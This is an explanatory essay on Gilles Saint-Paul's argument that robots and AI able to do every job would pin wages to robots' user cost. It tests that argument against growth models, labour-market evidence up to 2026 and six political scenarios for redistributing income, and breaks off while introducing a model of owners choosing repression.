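# Gilles Saint-Paul on robots, AI and the end of work

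## Saint-Paul's question and the lesson of economic history

The French economist Gilles Saint-Paul asks what would happen to wages, growth and politics if machines could do every job that people do. Economists usually answer fears about machines by pointing to history. Since the industrial revolution, new machines have destroyed many jobs, but most people have ended up richer and still at work. Saint-Paul accepts that record but doubts that the pattern will hold once robots, and the artificial intelligence (AI) that controls them, can do any task.

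Saint-Paul teaches at the École normale supérieure and the Paris School of Economics, and took his doctorate at MIT in 1990. Academia Europaea's short biography, *Gilles Saint-Paul*, lists the politics of labour market reform and the effect of information technology on wage inequality among his subjects. His main text on robots is *Robots : vers la fin du travail ?* ("towards the end of work?", 2017), an essay without equations. He gave it as a talk in March 2017 at a conference that an association of legal philosophers helped to organise, released it as a working paper that April, and published it the same year in the journal *Archives de philosophie du droit*. He discussed the same ideas for a general audience in *A World Without Work* (2018), an interview with CNRS News, the magazine of France's national research centre. A more technical paper, *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of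 Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025), models what happens to mass consumption when AI replaces skilled workers.

### How displaced workers found new jobs

Saint-Paul begins with people who fought new technology. He retells Marx's story of a sixteenth-century mayor of Danzig who had an inventor, Anton Muller, secretly strangled for building a loom that could weave up to six pieces at once. He adds the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s, and the more recent French resistance to electronic health-insurance cards and Uber. He takes their resistance seriously, because an innovation rarely helps everyone equally and some of those who resist it do stand to lose.

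Different machines hurt different workers. Henry Ford's assembly line made the craft knowledge of car builders obsolete, but it raised output so much that factory hands earned more and car prices fell sharply. Low-paid workers lost out when turnstiles in the Paris metro replaced the staff who punched tickets, scanners replaced cashiers, and door codes replaced concierges. Economists call a machine a substitute for workers it replaces and a complement to workers it makes more valuable. The same machine can be both, for different groups.

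Saint-Paul argues that the predictions of mass poverty failed because the economy adjusted. The innovation cuts costs, so prices fall and everyone's pay buys more. People spend part of the gain on other goods and new products, and that extra demand absorbs the extra output. Firms in the growing sectors raise wages to attract staff, and the displaced workers eventually move there. Richer people also want more free time, so each person works fewer hours. In his view, work has declined since the industrial revolution only in the sense that people have taken some of their higher income as leisure.

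"Sooner or later" can involve a lot of hardship, as Saint-Paul's own figures for the United States show. Between 1963 and 2005 the real wage of the least educated workers rose by 2.6 per cent, against 59 per cent for educated workers. Between 1979 and 1995 the hourly wage of the least educated fell by 20 per cent, wiping out all their gains since 1963. Someone who left school at 18 in 1979 would have been 34 before the decline stopped. The historical lesson therefore concerns the long run and the population as a whole, and it can hold even if millions of people do badly for half their careers.

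After 1995 the wages of the least educated rose again, although the wage gap kept widening. Saint-Paul sets out, and then questions, the hopeful view that inequality would level off and then shrink as more people learned the skills that computers had made more valuable. Something like that narrowing has since happened in America, but for a different reason. Verdugo (2025), in *L'IA et l'emploi*, reports a historic catch-up in low wages after the pandemic and attributes it to firms' strong demand for labour.

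### Routine tasks and the case for optimism

For a long time, economists thought that computers helped graduates and hurt everyone else. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed looking at tasks instead of schooling, and Saint-Paul builds on their approach. A routine task, whether manual or mental, is one that somebody can write down as explicit rules, which computers are good at following.

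Whether a job is routine does not depend simply on how much education it requires. Accountants and auditors need years of training, but much of their work follows set procedures, so software can take it over. Removal workers, gardeners and plumbers need less formal schooling, but every staircase and every leaking pipe is a little different, so Saint-Paul counts their work as non-routine and hard to automate.

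The distinction supports optimism because it suggests that displaced workers can find new jobs without extensive retraining. A ticket-puncher replaced by a turnstile does not have to become a software engineer. Some trades that machines cannot do are open to people with little schooling, and the move can be fairly quick. On this view, the computer revolution looks like the earlier ones, in which almost everybody benefited in the end, though unequally and perhaps permanently so.

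Saint-Paul then points out that this comfort depends on two conditions. Machines must remain unable to do non-routine work, in which someone has to decide alone what to do in an unusual situation. The routine work of skilled people must also remain too complicated to write as an algorithm. He thinks progress in robotics has put both conditions in doubt. His first piece of evidence against the optimists is the driverless car, even though he included transport in his list of sheltered trades one page earlier.

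### Why the precedent may fail

Each step in the historical story ends with a growing sector that needs people. Saint-Paul's core argument is that if robots can do the new jobs as well as the old ones, a firm that opens a new line of business buys robots instead of hiring the workers whom automation has displaced. He claims that people would then have to accept a wage no higher than the cost of the robot that could replace them, not that human work would vanish.

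Saint-Paul's essay argues that machines have always replaced some workers, but never all workers in all their possible jobs at once. The turnstile and the door code, for example, replaced people outright. In his interview with CNRS News, he oversimplifies a little when he says that machine tools under the old system made workers more productive without replacing them, whereas machines that run unassisted compete with workers directly.

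The premise is therefore very strong, because it has to cover jobs that nobody has invented yet. To support it in 2017, Saint-Paul drew mostly on two books by the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In a 2004 contest for driverless vehicles over about two hundred kilometres of desert, the best entrant covered only eight kilometres in several hours. Six years later, Google's cars were driving in Californian motorway traffic. In 2011 a computer program easily beat its human opponents at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants hear an answer and must supply the question.

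His third and most instructive case is Amazon's Kiva warehouse robot. Engineers found it very hard to give a robot the skill to pick one item off a crowded shelf. Kiva instead carries the whole shelving unit to a human packer, who takes the item and sends it off. The robot then returns the unit to the most convenient spot. Saint-Paul compares this to Ford's assembly line because both employers reorganised the work to make a non-routine task routine. Whether a job is routine can therefore change, so counting today's non-routine jobs will overstate how many are safe.

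But Kiva complements the packer, who is still there and works faster thanks to the robot. A quiz program, a self-driving car on a motorway and a shelf-carrying robot could do only a small part of human labour, and Saint-Paul extrapolates from them to the rest. He writes that one can imagine manual robotics speeding up one day as other fields have. He gives no date, and CNRS News sets the scenario 150 years in the future.

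Since the time of these examples, machines have advanced furthest in a direction that the task analysis did not lead people to expect. In *Verdugo, Grégory; L'IA et l'emploi*, a review of Verdugo's book, Urteaga (2025) quotes a list of what AI can do that includes translating, driving in traffic and writing poems. As of late 2026, AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a long series of steps on a computer, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots have advanced more slowly. In trials they can pick and pack parts on a production line, but people still do household plumbing.

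The first of Saint-Paul's two conditions no longer holds for much desk work, though it mostly holds for manual work. The second is much less relevant now, because it rested on the assumption that a programmer must spell out the rules of a task before a machine can do it, and modern AI learns from examples instead. Saint-Paul changed his position accordingly in the 2025 paper, where the skilled middle class is the group that AI replaces.

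Some economists with no particular attachment to his essay have also moved closer to his concern. In *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d'intelligence artificielle générale*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) considers "general" AI, meaning a system that matches or beats people at most economically valuable tasks. He argues that it would reach well beyond routine jobs into highly skilled professions, with unprecedented consequences, and he wants developers to build tools that help workers instead. He also signed "We Must Act Now", a public statement warning that AI could transform the economy faster, and on a larger scale, than the industrial revolution did. Its early signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, according to the trade site Developpez.com in *Les économistes commencent à se rallier à l'idée que l'IA détruit* (2026). The French Treasury's *L'intelligence artificielle,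 quels effets sur l'emploi ?* (Chopard, Cotet and colleagues, 2026) is more reserved. It agrees that AI has advanced strongly but describes the replacement of workers as only one of two opposing effects on the number of jobs.

### Rifkin and the French sceptics

People have wrongly predicted the end of work before. In *IA/Robots*, a set of slides for French schoolteachers, Askenazy (2023) quotes a 1966 American commission that expected automated machines to take over routine tasks. The commission, whose members included the economist Robert Solow, recommended a basic income and a government that would act as employer of last resort. By the late 1990s, people had the same fear about computers, according to Café IA (2025), a French training module on AI and work.

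The best-known book of that decade was *The End of Work* (1995) by the American writer Jeremy Rifkin. Rifkin argued that computers were eliminating jobs on farms, in factories and in offices at the same time, and that the new high-technology sector would hire too few people to make up the loss. Saint-Paul mentions the book only as a prophecy that economists do not generally take seriously. Both men think displaced workers may have nowhere to go, but for different reasons. Rifkin expected the new sectors to be too small, while Saint-Paul does not dispute their size but expects robots to fill the jobs in them. Rifkin was also describing a process already under way, so his claim could be tested, and it failed. Unemployment in the European Union in 2023 was the lowest since the series began, as Verdugo notes, and in France the lowest since 1982. Saint-Paul's claim is harder to test because it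 is conditional, and good employment figures cannot refute it while the condition remains unmet.

In *Schumpeter et les robots* (2017), Patrick Artus, then chief economist at the French bank Natixis, compared the rich countries of the OECD and found no significant correlation between the number of robots and the unemployment rate, at any level of qualification. Robots do destroy jobs where firms install them. Artus estimates that French industry would employ 17 per cent fewer people for the same output if it had as many robots per worker as Germany. But the lost jobs reappear elsewhere, in shops, transport and property services.

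This is good news for employment, but it does not fit the historical lesson well. Saint-Paul argues that displaced workers end up in the most dynamic sectors, where pay is rising. Artus finds that they move into sheltered services, where productivity in France is 35 per cent lower. He remarks that a technology with this effect is new, because technical progress normally moves a whole economy upmarket.

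The correlation between robot use and low unemployment is weak evidence. Artus admits that other researchers find net job losses and that it is early to judge. One of the studies he lists is by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found, according to the Paris School of Economics' summary of *Robots*, that one industrial robot destroys 6.2 jobs in the surrounding area. Askenazy argues that firms automate most where workers are scarce, and cites research linking ageing populations to robot use. If so, robots and low unemployment will occur in the same countries even if robots destroy jobs. In 2016, France had 1.2 industrial robots for every hundred manufacturing jobs, and South Korea, far ahead of the other countries Artus lists, had 5.5. Comparisons within that range are a poor guide to an economy in which robots do everything.

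In *IA et emploi* (2019), the economist Philippe Askenazy and the computer scientist Francis Bach dispute the premise. They argue that AI has technological and social limits, though they concede that their analysis is speculative. Askenazy's later slides list obstacles including the difficulty of explaining what an AI system has done, ethical objections and conservatism. Japan has good reason to want robot carers, yet three types were in use in only 10 to 20 per cent of its care homes. Askenazy adds that technology companies, car makers and academics all profit from the excitement. Their interest may well explain why the alarm spreads so easily, but it has no bearing on whether the alarm is justified.

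The technological half of this argument is much weaker now than it was in 2019. The social half has held up better, because firms, regulators and training systems still need years to absorb a new technology. But slow adoption only delays Saint-Paul's scenario. To rule it out, the sceptics would need to show that machines will never do some large class of jobs as cheaply as people, which they can't do by listing today's obstacles.

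Verdugo, a labour economist, is more cautious. In the passages that Urteaga quotes, he holds that past technological revolutions created jobs and made them more varied, though they increased inequality at first. He is not confident that AI will follow the same pattern. Most studies of AI at work give the tool to a random group of employees and compare their output with that of colleagues who lack it, and such comparisons cannot predict what happens once the whole economy reorganises around AI. He assumes only that machines will spread slowly and in ways that surprise everyone.

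The sceptics have one argument that does not depend on a forecast about technology. Birth rates are falling across the industrialised world, and Verdugo expects a shortage of recruits to be a bigger problem in the coming decades than any end of work. Askenazy and Bach even ask instead whether AI and robots will be enough for ageing Western societies that are closed to immigration. This seems sound as a forecast of the next twenty years, but it does not apply to Saint-Paul's case. A shortage of carers raises their pay only as long as nobody can buy a machine that does the job. Once such machines are on sale, an ageing country that needs more care will buy more of them, and a human carer's pay will depend on the price of the machines.

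## How wages are set when robots can do every job

Saint-Paul argues that if robots can do every job, a worker's equilibrium wage will equal the user cost of a robot that does the same work. The equilibrium wage is the wage at which employers want as much labour as workers offer. The user cost is the cost of running the robot for a period, including maintenance and the cost of the money tied up in it.

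In Saint-Paul's example, a robot with a user cost of €200 a month does the work of one full-time employee. An employer who had to pay a person €210 would use the robot instead. If people offered to work for €190, employers would drop their robots and compete for workers until the wage rose back to €200. The robot's cost is therefore both a floor and a ceiling for wages, as long as employers use at least some robots. If engineers improve the robot so that it replaces two employees for the same €200, the wage falls to €100.

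French employers may not legally pay a full-time worker €200 a month, and few people would take the job. Human work is therefore sure to survive only in a labour market with no minimum wage and no benefits. In an actual welfare state, if the equilibrium wage were €200, employers would buy robots and most people would have no job, so Saint-Paul's claim differs less from "the end of work" in practice than in theory.

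### Why investment stops raising wages

Investment normally raises wages because new equipment needs people to run it. Saint-Paul again uses Amazon as his example. To expand, it has to recruit, and if every firm wants to expand at once, they all bid for a limited number of workers. Wages rise until firms no longer want to hire more people than there are. Because workers are scarce, part of the firms' profits goes to them. The scarcity also limits investment, because once wages are high enough, another warehouse is no longer profitable.

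Once robots can do any warehouse job, Amazon can expand by buying more Kiva robots, built by machine tools and other robots. It does not have to outbid other employers for staff, so pay stays at €200 however many warehouses it opens. The owners of capital and robots receive all the growth.

Robots that can do every job also remove an old limit on growth. Economists have long held that a country cannot get richer forever just by adding machines, since a tenth lathe is of little use in a workshop with three operators. Because of these diminishing returns, long-run growth has depended on new inventions, and Saint-Paul notes that some economists doubt whether inventions can keep coming at the old pace. But if robots can supply the labour, labour becomes another kind of capital, and the workshop can add an operator with every lathe. What Saint-Paul calls robotised growth can then continue by adding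 capital and robots, without more workers or new inventions.

This part of his argument is standard theory. Aghion, Antonin and Bunel (2019), in *Intelligence artificielle, croissance et emploi*, survey growth models in which machines take over tasks one by one. Once machines do all of them, output is proportional to capital (Y = AK, where A is the output from each unit of capital). Without further inventions, the economy grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the share of income that people save and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Automation alone therefore does not guarantee growth, because people must also save enough to replace worn-out machines and add new ones.

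### The argument in a small model

Saint-Paul's essay has no equations. The model below only illustrates his reasoning, but it makes some of his claims easier to check.

Y = K^a (L + bR)^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and tools, L is the number of workers and R is the number of robots. Each robot does the work of b people. The number a measures how much ordinary capital contributes to output, and textbooks often set it at one-third. People can turn a unit of output into one unit of either K or R.

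Investors will put money into both only if both earn the same return. That condition fixes the amount of ordinary capital for each unit of labour, human or robot, at a/((1−a)b). A worker's productivity depends on how much capital he or she has to work with, so the wage is fixed too:

wage = a^a (1−a)^(1−a) b^(−a)

return on capital = a^a (1−a)^(1−a) b^(1−a)

Neither the number of workers nor the stock of capital appears in these formulas. This is what Saint-Paul means when he writes that wages no longer depend on whether labour is scarce relative to capital. The table gives the results for 100 workers, with a = 1/3 and b = 1.

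| Capital and robots together | Robots | Output | Wage per worker | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 63 | 0.42 | 67% |
| 50 | 0 | 79 | 0.53 | 67% |
| 200 | 100 | 159 | 0.53 | 33% |
| 800 | 500 | 476 | 0.53 | 11% |

Until the capital stock reaches 50, investment raises wages as it does today. Beyond that point, building robots becomes profitable, and output can grow sixfold while the wage stays the same.

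Doubling robots' productivity, b, cuts the wage by about 21 per cent and raises the return on capital by about 59 per cent. In Saint-Paul's example the wage halves because he holds the robot's cost at €200, which is reasonable for one new type of robot in a large economy. But if all robots become twice as productive, more people want to invest in them, savers can demand a higher return, and robots cost more to finance. If financing makes up the whole user cost, that cost rises from €200 to about €317. Each robot replaces two people, so the wage falls from €200 to about €159, compared with €100 in his example.

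Saint-Paul also thinks some workers could come out ahead over a lifetime, because their savings earn the higher return on the more productive machines. He says this is more likely if workers save a lot and if returns to the tasks that people and robots perform diminish only weakly. Suppose a worker saves a fixed part of each month's pay and lives on the proceeds in retirement, and the machines those savings buy last just that long. After b doubles, this worker spends 21 per cent less while working and 26 per cent more in retirement. With a = 1/10, which makes returns to labour diminish more weakly, the loss is only 7 per cent and the gain is 74 per cent. The higher return doesn't help people who have no savings, and it is hard to save out of €200 a month.

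Saint-Paul says one kind of innovation still raises wages. In his account, doubling the speed or load of a Kiva robot lowers them, but an increase in the value of the goods it carries, perhaps because someone has invented a new generation of smartphones, raises the wage and the robot's earnings in proportion. That seems right when the phones first come out, but the wage increase does not last. Warehouse robots now earn more than they cost, so investors order more of them until earnings fall back to the user cost, and the wage falls too. By Saint-Paul's own rule, wages can rise permanently only if robots become more expensive to use, and better phones do not make robots more expensive to use.

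His claim does hold for an improvement that reaches the whole economy. If every combination of capital and labour produces 10 per cent more, the return on all investment rises by 10 per cent. The cost of financing a robot then rises by the same proportion, and so does the wage.

The model also leaves out resources in fixed supply, such as land. Robots end the scarcity of labour but not of land, so including land brings back diminishing returns. Each new robot then earns less than the last, growth from accumulation slows, and wages fall with the return on robots.

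### What could hold robotised growth back

Saint-Paul doubts that robotised growth would start by itself, even if it were technically possible. He assumes that most saving comes from wages, because people put money aside during their working lives for retirement and emergencies. If wages stop growing, this saving stops growing too and can pay for only a limited number of robots.

People who live on income from robots do not have this problem, since their income grows with the number they own. Saint-Paul accepts that they could accumulate without limit. But if they own little at the start, they will take a very long time to matter. A fortune that grows by 4 per cent a year takes about 117 years to grow a hundredfold. Low saving therefore causes a delay, and Saint-Paul concedes in a footnote that the owners would eventually receive almost all national income. The delay could be fairly short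 in a country where property income is already large.

He then argues that these owners may not want to go on accumulating, because a small group cannot consume everything the robots could make. If they expect to run out of things to want, they have no reason to save, so they stop adding robots. Saint-Paul describes this as a problem of market size, though it may mean that robots are never built rather than that goods go unsold.

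This is the less convincing of his two arguments. It requires rich people to have limited wants, whereas the owners who end up with nearly all national income must never be satisfied. Saint-Paul suggests later in the essay that the very rich would spend their money on political influence, and it is hard to say how much influence would be enough. If he is right about saving, though, a transfer to people who save more than the owners do could speed up growth.

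### Schooling without an economic purpose

People now go to school partly to earn more. Saint-Paul thinks this economic gain would become very small and the school system would be economically obsolete. Schools, like automation, work by formalising and standardising knowledge, so they have concentrated on routine mental work such as accounting. They could try to teach creativity and "complex communication" instead, but he doubts that such a standardised institution can. Education would become a leisure activity, and he questions whether the state should still make it free and compulsory or insist on a common core of knowledge.

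Saint-Paul then asks what could replace schools, whose job, in his view, is to give everyone enough skill to stay out of poverty. He proposes giving each citizen property rights over robots. In his example, someone who owned ten robots outright, each bringing in €200 a month, would have €2,000 a month before maintenance. A person in debt could sell their robots, which they can't do with an education.

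Saint-Paul's conclusion about schools does not quite follow from his theory of wages. If pay equals the cost of the robot that could replace the worker, a surgeon will still earn more than a cleaner as long as a robot surgeon costs more than a robot cleaner. Schooling loses its value only if the same cheap machine can do both jobs. That may happen, because copying software costs almost nothing, but the theory does not imply it. Pascual Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on industrial robots, takes the opposite view. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that general AI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them". In his view, a skill is worth what the computing power needed to replace it could earn elsewhere.

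### Almost every job, or every job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) presents the formal model closest to Saint-Paul's essay. It assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work, and divides that work into "bottleneck" tasks, which are essential for growth, and "supplementary" tasks, which are not. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck tasks, but some supplementary tasks may be left entirely to people. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the work, so this value limits pay even in jobs that machines never do. Labour's share of national income approaches zero.

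Other economists reach similar results by different routes. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), labour's share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation once automation is advanced enough. Machines that can do everything and outnumber people will earn more for their owners than people earn by working. (Customers who insist on a human would be an exception.)

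But these results depend on what happens in the last few tasks. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that computers already do an enormous number of things, yet households spend only a tiny part of their budgets on them. When machines make something very cheap, its share of spending can shrink, and the money goes to what is still scarce, which includes human labor if people are still needed for something essential.

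Aghion and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let β be the share of tasks that machines do, and let ρ be a negative number, which means that the tasks are complements: more of one is little use without more of the others. Then

capital's income / labour's income = (β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

Automation raises the first term, while accumulating capital lowers the second. For example, if ρ = −1, machines do half the tasks and there are four units of capital per worker, then capital earns a quarter of what labour earns, so workers get 80 per cent of all income. If the machines' share of tasks then rises to two-thirds and the capital stays the same, capital and labour each get half of all income.

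Labour's share therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds compared with capital accumulation. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, labour's share can hold steady even as the automated share approaches 100 per cent, but it collapses if machines take over every task. So an economy in which robots do 99 per cent of tasks could look nothing like the one Saint-Paul describes, provided the last 1 per cent is essential. This is probably the best answer to him, because it accepts very rapid progress in AI and still explains why wages might rise. Restrepo would reply that growing computing power makes it worthwhile to automate precisely those essential tasks.

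### Evidence from robots and from AI

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets that were more and less exposed to industrial robots. The 2017 version of their study found a loss of 6.2 jobs per robot and a fall in wages of up to 0.75 per cent for each extra robot per thousand workers, according to Center for Jobs' *Evidence That Robots Are Winning the Race for American Jobs* (2026). In the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, wages fell by 0.42 per cent.

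Aghion and colleagues applied the same method to French employment zones between 1994 and 2014. They found that each additional robot eliminated ten jobs and that workers with little education suffered more, the opposite of what one would expect if schooling had already lost its value. Comparisons between areas miss the jobs that cheaper goods create in the rest of the country, which may be one reason Artus found no link between robots and unemployment when he compared whole countries. The results confirm that a machine can hurt the workers it competes with, which nobody in this debate denies. But the robots in these studies did a narrow range of factory work, and displaced workers could still look for jobs that no robot could do.

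The American figures for 2026 look more like Saint-Paul's scenario. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on course to be the first since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half. Another official measure of workers' share, cited in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), stayed between about 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, but had fallen to 52.8 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

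The decline in labour's share began long before modern AI, and economists disagree about how much of it is real. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, finds that labour's share, "correctly measured", has not fallen since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The American think tank ITIF points out that national accounts count the rent homeowners could have charged as income. Rental income rose by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent. ITIF blames the faster growth in rental income on too little housebuilding.

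Even a real decline in the labour share would not show that robots hold wages down, because the share can also fall when pay is growing but profits are growing faster. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, because automation made the remaining work more productive. They think further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they studied. In Saint-Paul's economy, by contrast, the share falls because wages have stopped responding to growth, so the test is whether pay has stopped rising with investment.

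The employment figures are also ambiguous. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who made the estimate say that firms are failing to hire rather than laying people off, and that possible causes include AI, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The growth elsewhere fits the historical pattern, whereas in Saint-Paul's scenario robots would be taking those jobs too.

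Studies of particular occupations disagree about whether AI affects jobs or pay. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records up to September 2025 and found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Experienced workers kept their jobs, and pay changed little. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations by actual AI use. They found no effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations with the most AI use, and the lowest-paid workers lost most.

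Lower pay with unchanged employment is closer to what Saint-Paul's theory predicts for a labour market in which wages can adjust freely. More exactly, the theory predicts that if a machine can do a job completely, pay for that job should fall with the price of the machine, however low that price goes. Neither study tests this prediction. Most people who use AI tools are still paid far more than the tools cost, which suggests that employers still need the people as well.

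## Six ways to distribute income when work no longer pays

If growth driven by robots stalls for lack of saving, as Saint-Paul fears, taxing the owners of robots and giving the money to workers could speed it up. The transfers come out of income from capital and robots, so unlike wages, they grow with the number of robots. Workers save part of the transfers, their savings finance more robots, and the income from those robots funds larger transfers.

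This works only if workers save a larger share of the transfer than the owners would have saved. Suppose the owners hold all the robots, earn 10 per cent a year on them and save a fifth of that income. Their saving adds 2 per cent a year to the stock of robots, before wear and tear. If a tax moves half the income to workers who save two-fifths of it, total saving adds 3 per cent. If the workers save only a tenth, it adds 1.5 per cent, and the tax slows growth.

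Saint-Paul gives two reasons why owners might save less than workers. Owners may be old and running down their wealth, or they may expect to run out of things to want. *The rise of the 1% and the fall of the labor share* (Jacobs, 2025) instead models wealthy households as saving more than others. In this model, automation shifts income towards the wealthy, their extra saving lowers the interest rate, and cheaper finance leads firms to automate further. If the rich continue to save more than others, redistribution will slow robotised growth.

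In a footnote, Saint-Paul accepts that this could happen, but adds that the lost growth would have benefited only the owners. The tax would still raise most people's living standards and tie them to national income. How high the tax should be depends on when a person is born. A 25 per cent tax in an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year pays for smaller transfers than a 50 per cent tax in one that grows by 1 per cent, but only for about 35 years. After that its transfers are larger, so distant descendants would prefer the lower tax even if they owned no robots.

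Saint-Paul wants to predict which kinds of redistribution, if any, would emerge once robots can do every job, not to recommend any of them. The abstract of his essay lists five scenarios, but the text has six because it treats a society of rentiers, people who live on income from property, as a separate case. CNRS News presents all six as possible futures for the twenty-second century.

### Voters tax the robots

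In the social-democratic scenario, workers vote to tax capital and live on the proceeds. The further their wages fall behind the owners' incomes, the more they gain from a higher tax. In the long run, transfers make up almost all their income, and they vote for the rate that raises the most revenue. A higher rate would bring in less money because it would shrink the income that the state can tax. Saint-Paul told CNRS News that France and Greece could follow this scenario, since people there save relatively little and the state already redistributes a lot.

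The weak point is that a factory without workers can move anywhere. Employers today put up with high taxes partly because they need a country's skilled people, but robot owners would not need them. The economist Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that only a global, highly progressive tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been.

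Another option is to tax robots. Economists advised against this for the near future, according to an editor's note in the interview, but CNRS News reports that such a tax would become viable and even necessary in a fully robotised world. The theory of wages suggests that this is because a tax that discourages investment holds back pay today, but would do workers less harm once investment no longer raises wages. Workers would even gain directly, since a tax of €50 a month on a robot that costs €200 a month would raise the wage of a person competing with it to as much as €250.

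*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) simulates a less extreme economy, in which automation raises total consumption but lowers that of low-skilled people with little wealth. A tax heavy enough to stop automation protects the wages of exposed workers but slows growth by reducing productivity and investment.

Workers are also less certain to vote for redistribution than Saint-Paul assumes. People whose jobs are highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to raise their pay, and *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers Western Europe, argues that this is more likely to weaken than strengthen their support for redistribution. Falling wages might change their minds. But many people who would gain from redistribution already vote for right-wing populists, and *What is Work For?* (2026) looks for an explanation in what work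 gives people besides money. Even a majority that wants transfers may not want to tax capital heavily. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2023), in *Growth, Income Distribution and Policy Implications of Automation*, find that a majority of workers would choose lower capital taxes while automation is under way, and only somewhat higher ones in the long run.

Voters can also limit automation itself, an option Saint-Paul leaves out. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, treat the level of automation as a political choice. Automation raises productivity but lowers labour's share of income, so households that live mainly on wages want less of it than those that live mainly on capital. When wealth is more concentrated than labour, a democracy automates less than would maximise output. If people had one vote per dollar, the country might automate too much. Greater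 concentration of wealth strengthens both tendencies. In a calibration to American data, a change of political regime can greatly shift labour's share of income.

This makes the social-democratic scenario less plausible, because voters might block robots before they produced much income to tax. Voters would have less reason to do so if they were sure of receiving their transfers, which grow with the number of robots. So the scenario probably requires a tax that people already trust before most of them lose their earnings.

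### Owners or employers pay instead

In the clientelist scenario, robot owners pay ordinary people directly, without going through the state or an employer, in return for political support. They do this partly to keep voters from imposing high taxes and partly because they want political influence for its own sake. Saint-Paul compares the result to the Roman Empire, with robots as the slaves, their owners as the patricians and everyone else as a plebs that lives on bread and circuses.

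The payments last as long as ordinary people's support is worth buying. Under a secure oligarchy it may be worth very little, and Saint-Paul expects people whom robots have impoverished to have hardly any influence there. He also imagines a happier outcome. Nineteenth-century states that let only the propertied vote eventually widened the franchise and paid for mass schooling. Oligarchs might similarly buy lasting peace by giving the plebs enough robots to live on, which would turn everyone into a rentier. (In his later paper on AI and oligarchy, Saint-Paul has oligarchs choose between a universal basic income and blocking AI.)

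In Saint-Paul's "neo-Fordist" scenario, large firms would keep well-paid jobs that produce little, so that people can buy what the robots make. He tells CNRS News that the staff would give largely irrelevant PowerPoint presentations and attend long, pointless meetings. A job would become a right to an income. The idea goes back to Henry Ford, who believed that well-paid workers would buy Ford cars. Saint-Paul also cites the managers of the 1960s, whose salaries created a mass market for better furniture, cars and hi-fi.

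He also explains why the arrangement is unstable. Employees can spend their pay on other firms' products. Ford could overlook this until about 1927, when Chevrolet first offered a car as cheap as the Model T. A rival that pays only the equilibrium wage can charge less, sell to other firms' well-paid staff and drive those firms out of business. Neo-Fordism therefore needs a few large companies that agree on wages and prices. Saint-Paul found this fairly plausible in 2017 because Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated so much of the digital economy.

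But even a perfect cartel would lose money this way. If one company sold everything and paid someone €2,000 a month for useless work, it would get back at most €2,000 in sales, and it would still have to pay to make the goods. The jobs must therefore serve some other purpose, such as social harmony, which CNRS News mentions alongside the need for customers.

### Heirs vote the welfare state away

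The rentier scenario grows out of the social-democratic one. Some workers save part of their transfers and leave the money to their children. Their inherited wealth grows as fast as the stock of robots, and their saving speeds up economic growth. These families also come to oppose taxes on capital. Once there are enough of them, redistribution no longer has majority support and ends. The heirs live on the income from their robots. People who inherit nothing have only a wage too small to save from, so their children will be poor too. Saint-Paul tells CNRS News that Germany, where people save a lot, could develop this way.

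An inheritance tax could prevent the split, as could a rule that puts part of every transfer into a blocked account for the recipient's descendants. Saint-Paul sees no reason to think voters would support either, because only the poor of future generations would benefit.

Jacobs and Zamparelli lend some support to this scenario, since in their model too a household's politics depend on where its income comes from. But owning some robots is not enough to turn a voter against redistribution. If the state taxes all robot income at one rate and pays everyone the same amount, anyone with fewer robots than average gains. If nine families own 10 robots each and a tenth owns 110, the average is 20. A 10 per cent tax then costs each of the nine families the income of one robot and pays them the income of two, so they have a reason to vote for it even though they are rentiers.

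Most voters would no longer support redistribution if the heirs' wealth were fairly equal, or if only people without robots received payments. Equal wealth seems unlikely. Trammell describes a trend towards private ownership of the most profitable investments, especially AI start-ups, which the very rich can buy into directly but ordinary pension savers cannot. Large fortunes would then grow faster than small ones.

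### Why owners might choose repression

Saint-Paul has no scenario in which the owners rule by force. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a state that serves the owners of capital. Workers can revolt and, if they win, confiscate the capital. They have more reason to revolt when wages are low compared with income from capital. Each firm that automates therefore slightly raises the risk of revolt for all owners, and no firm takes this into account.

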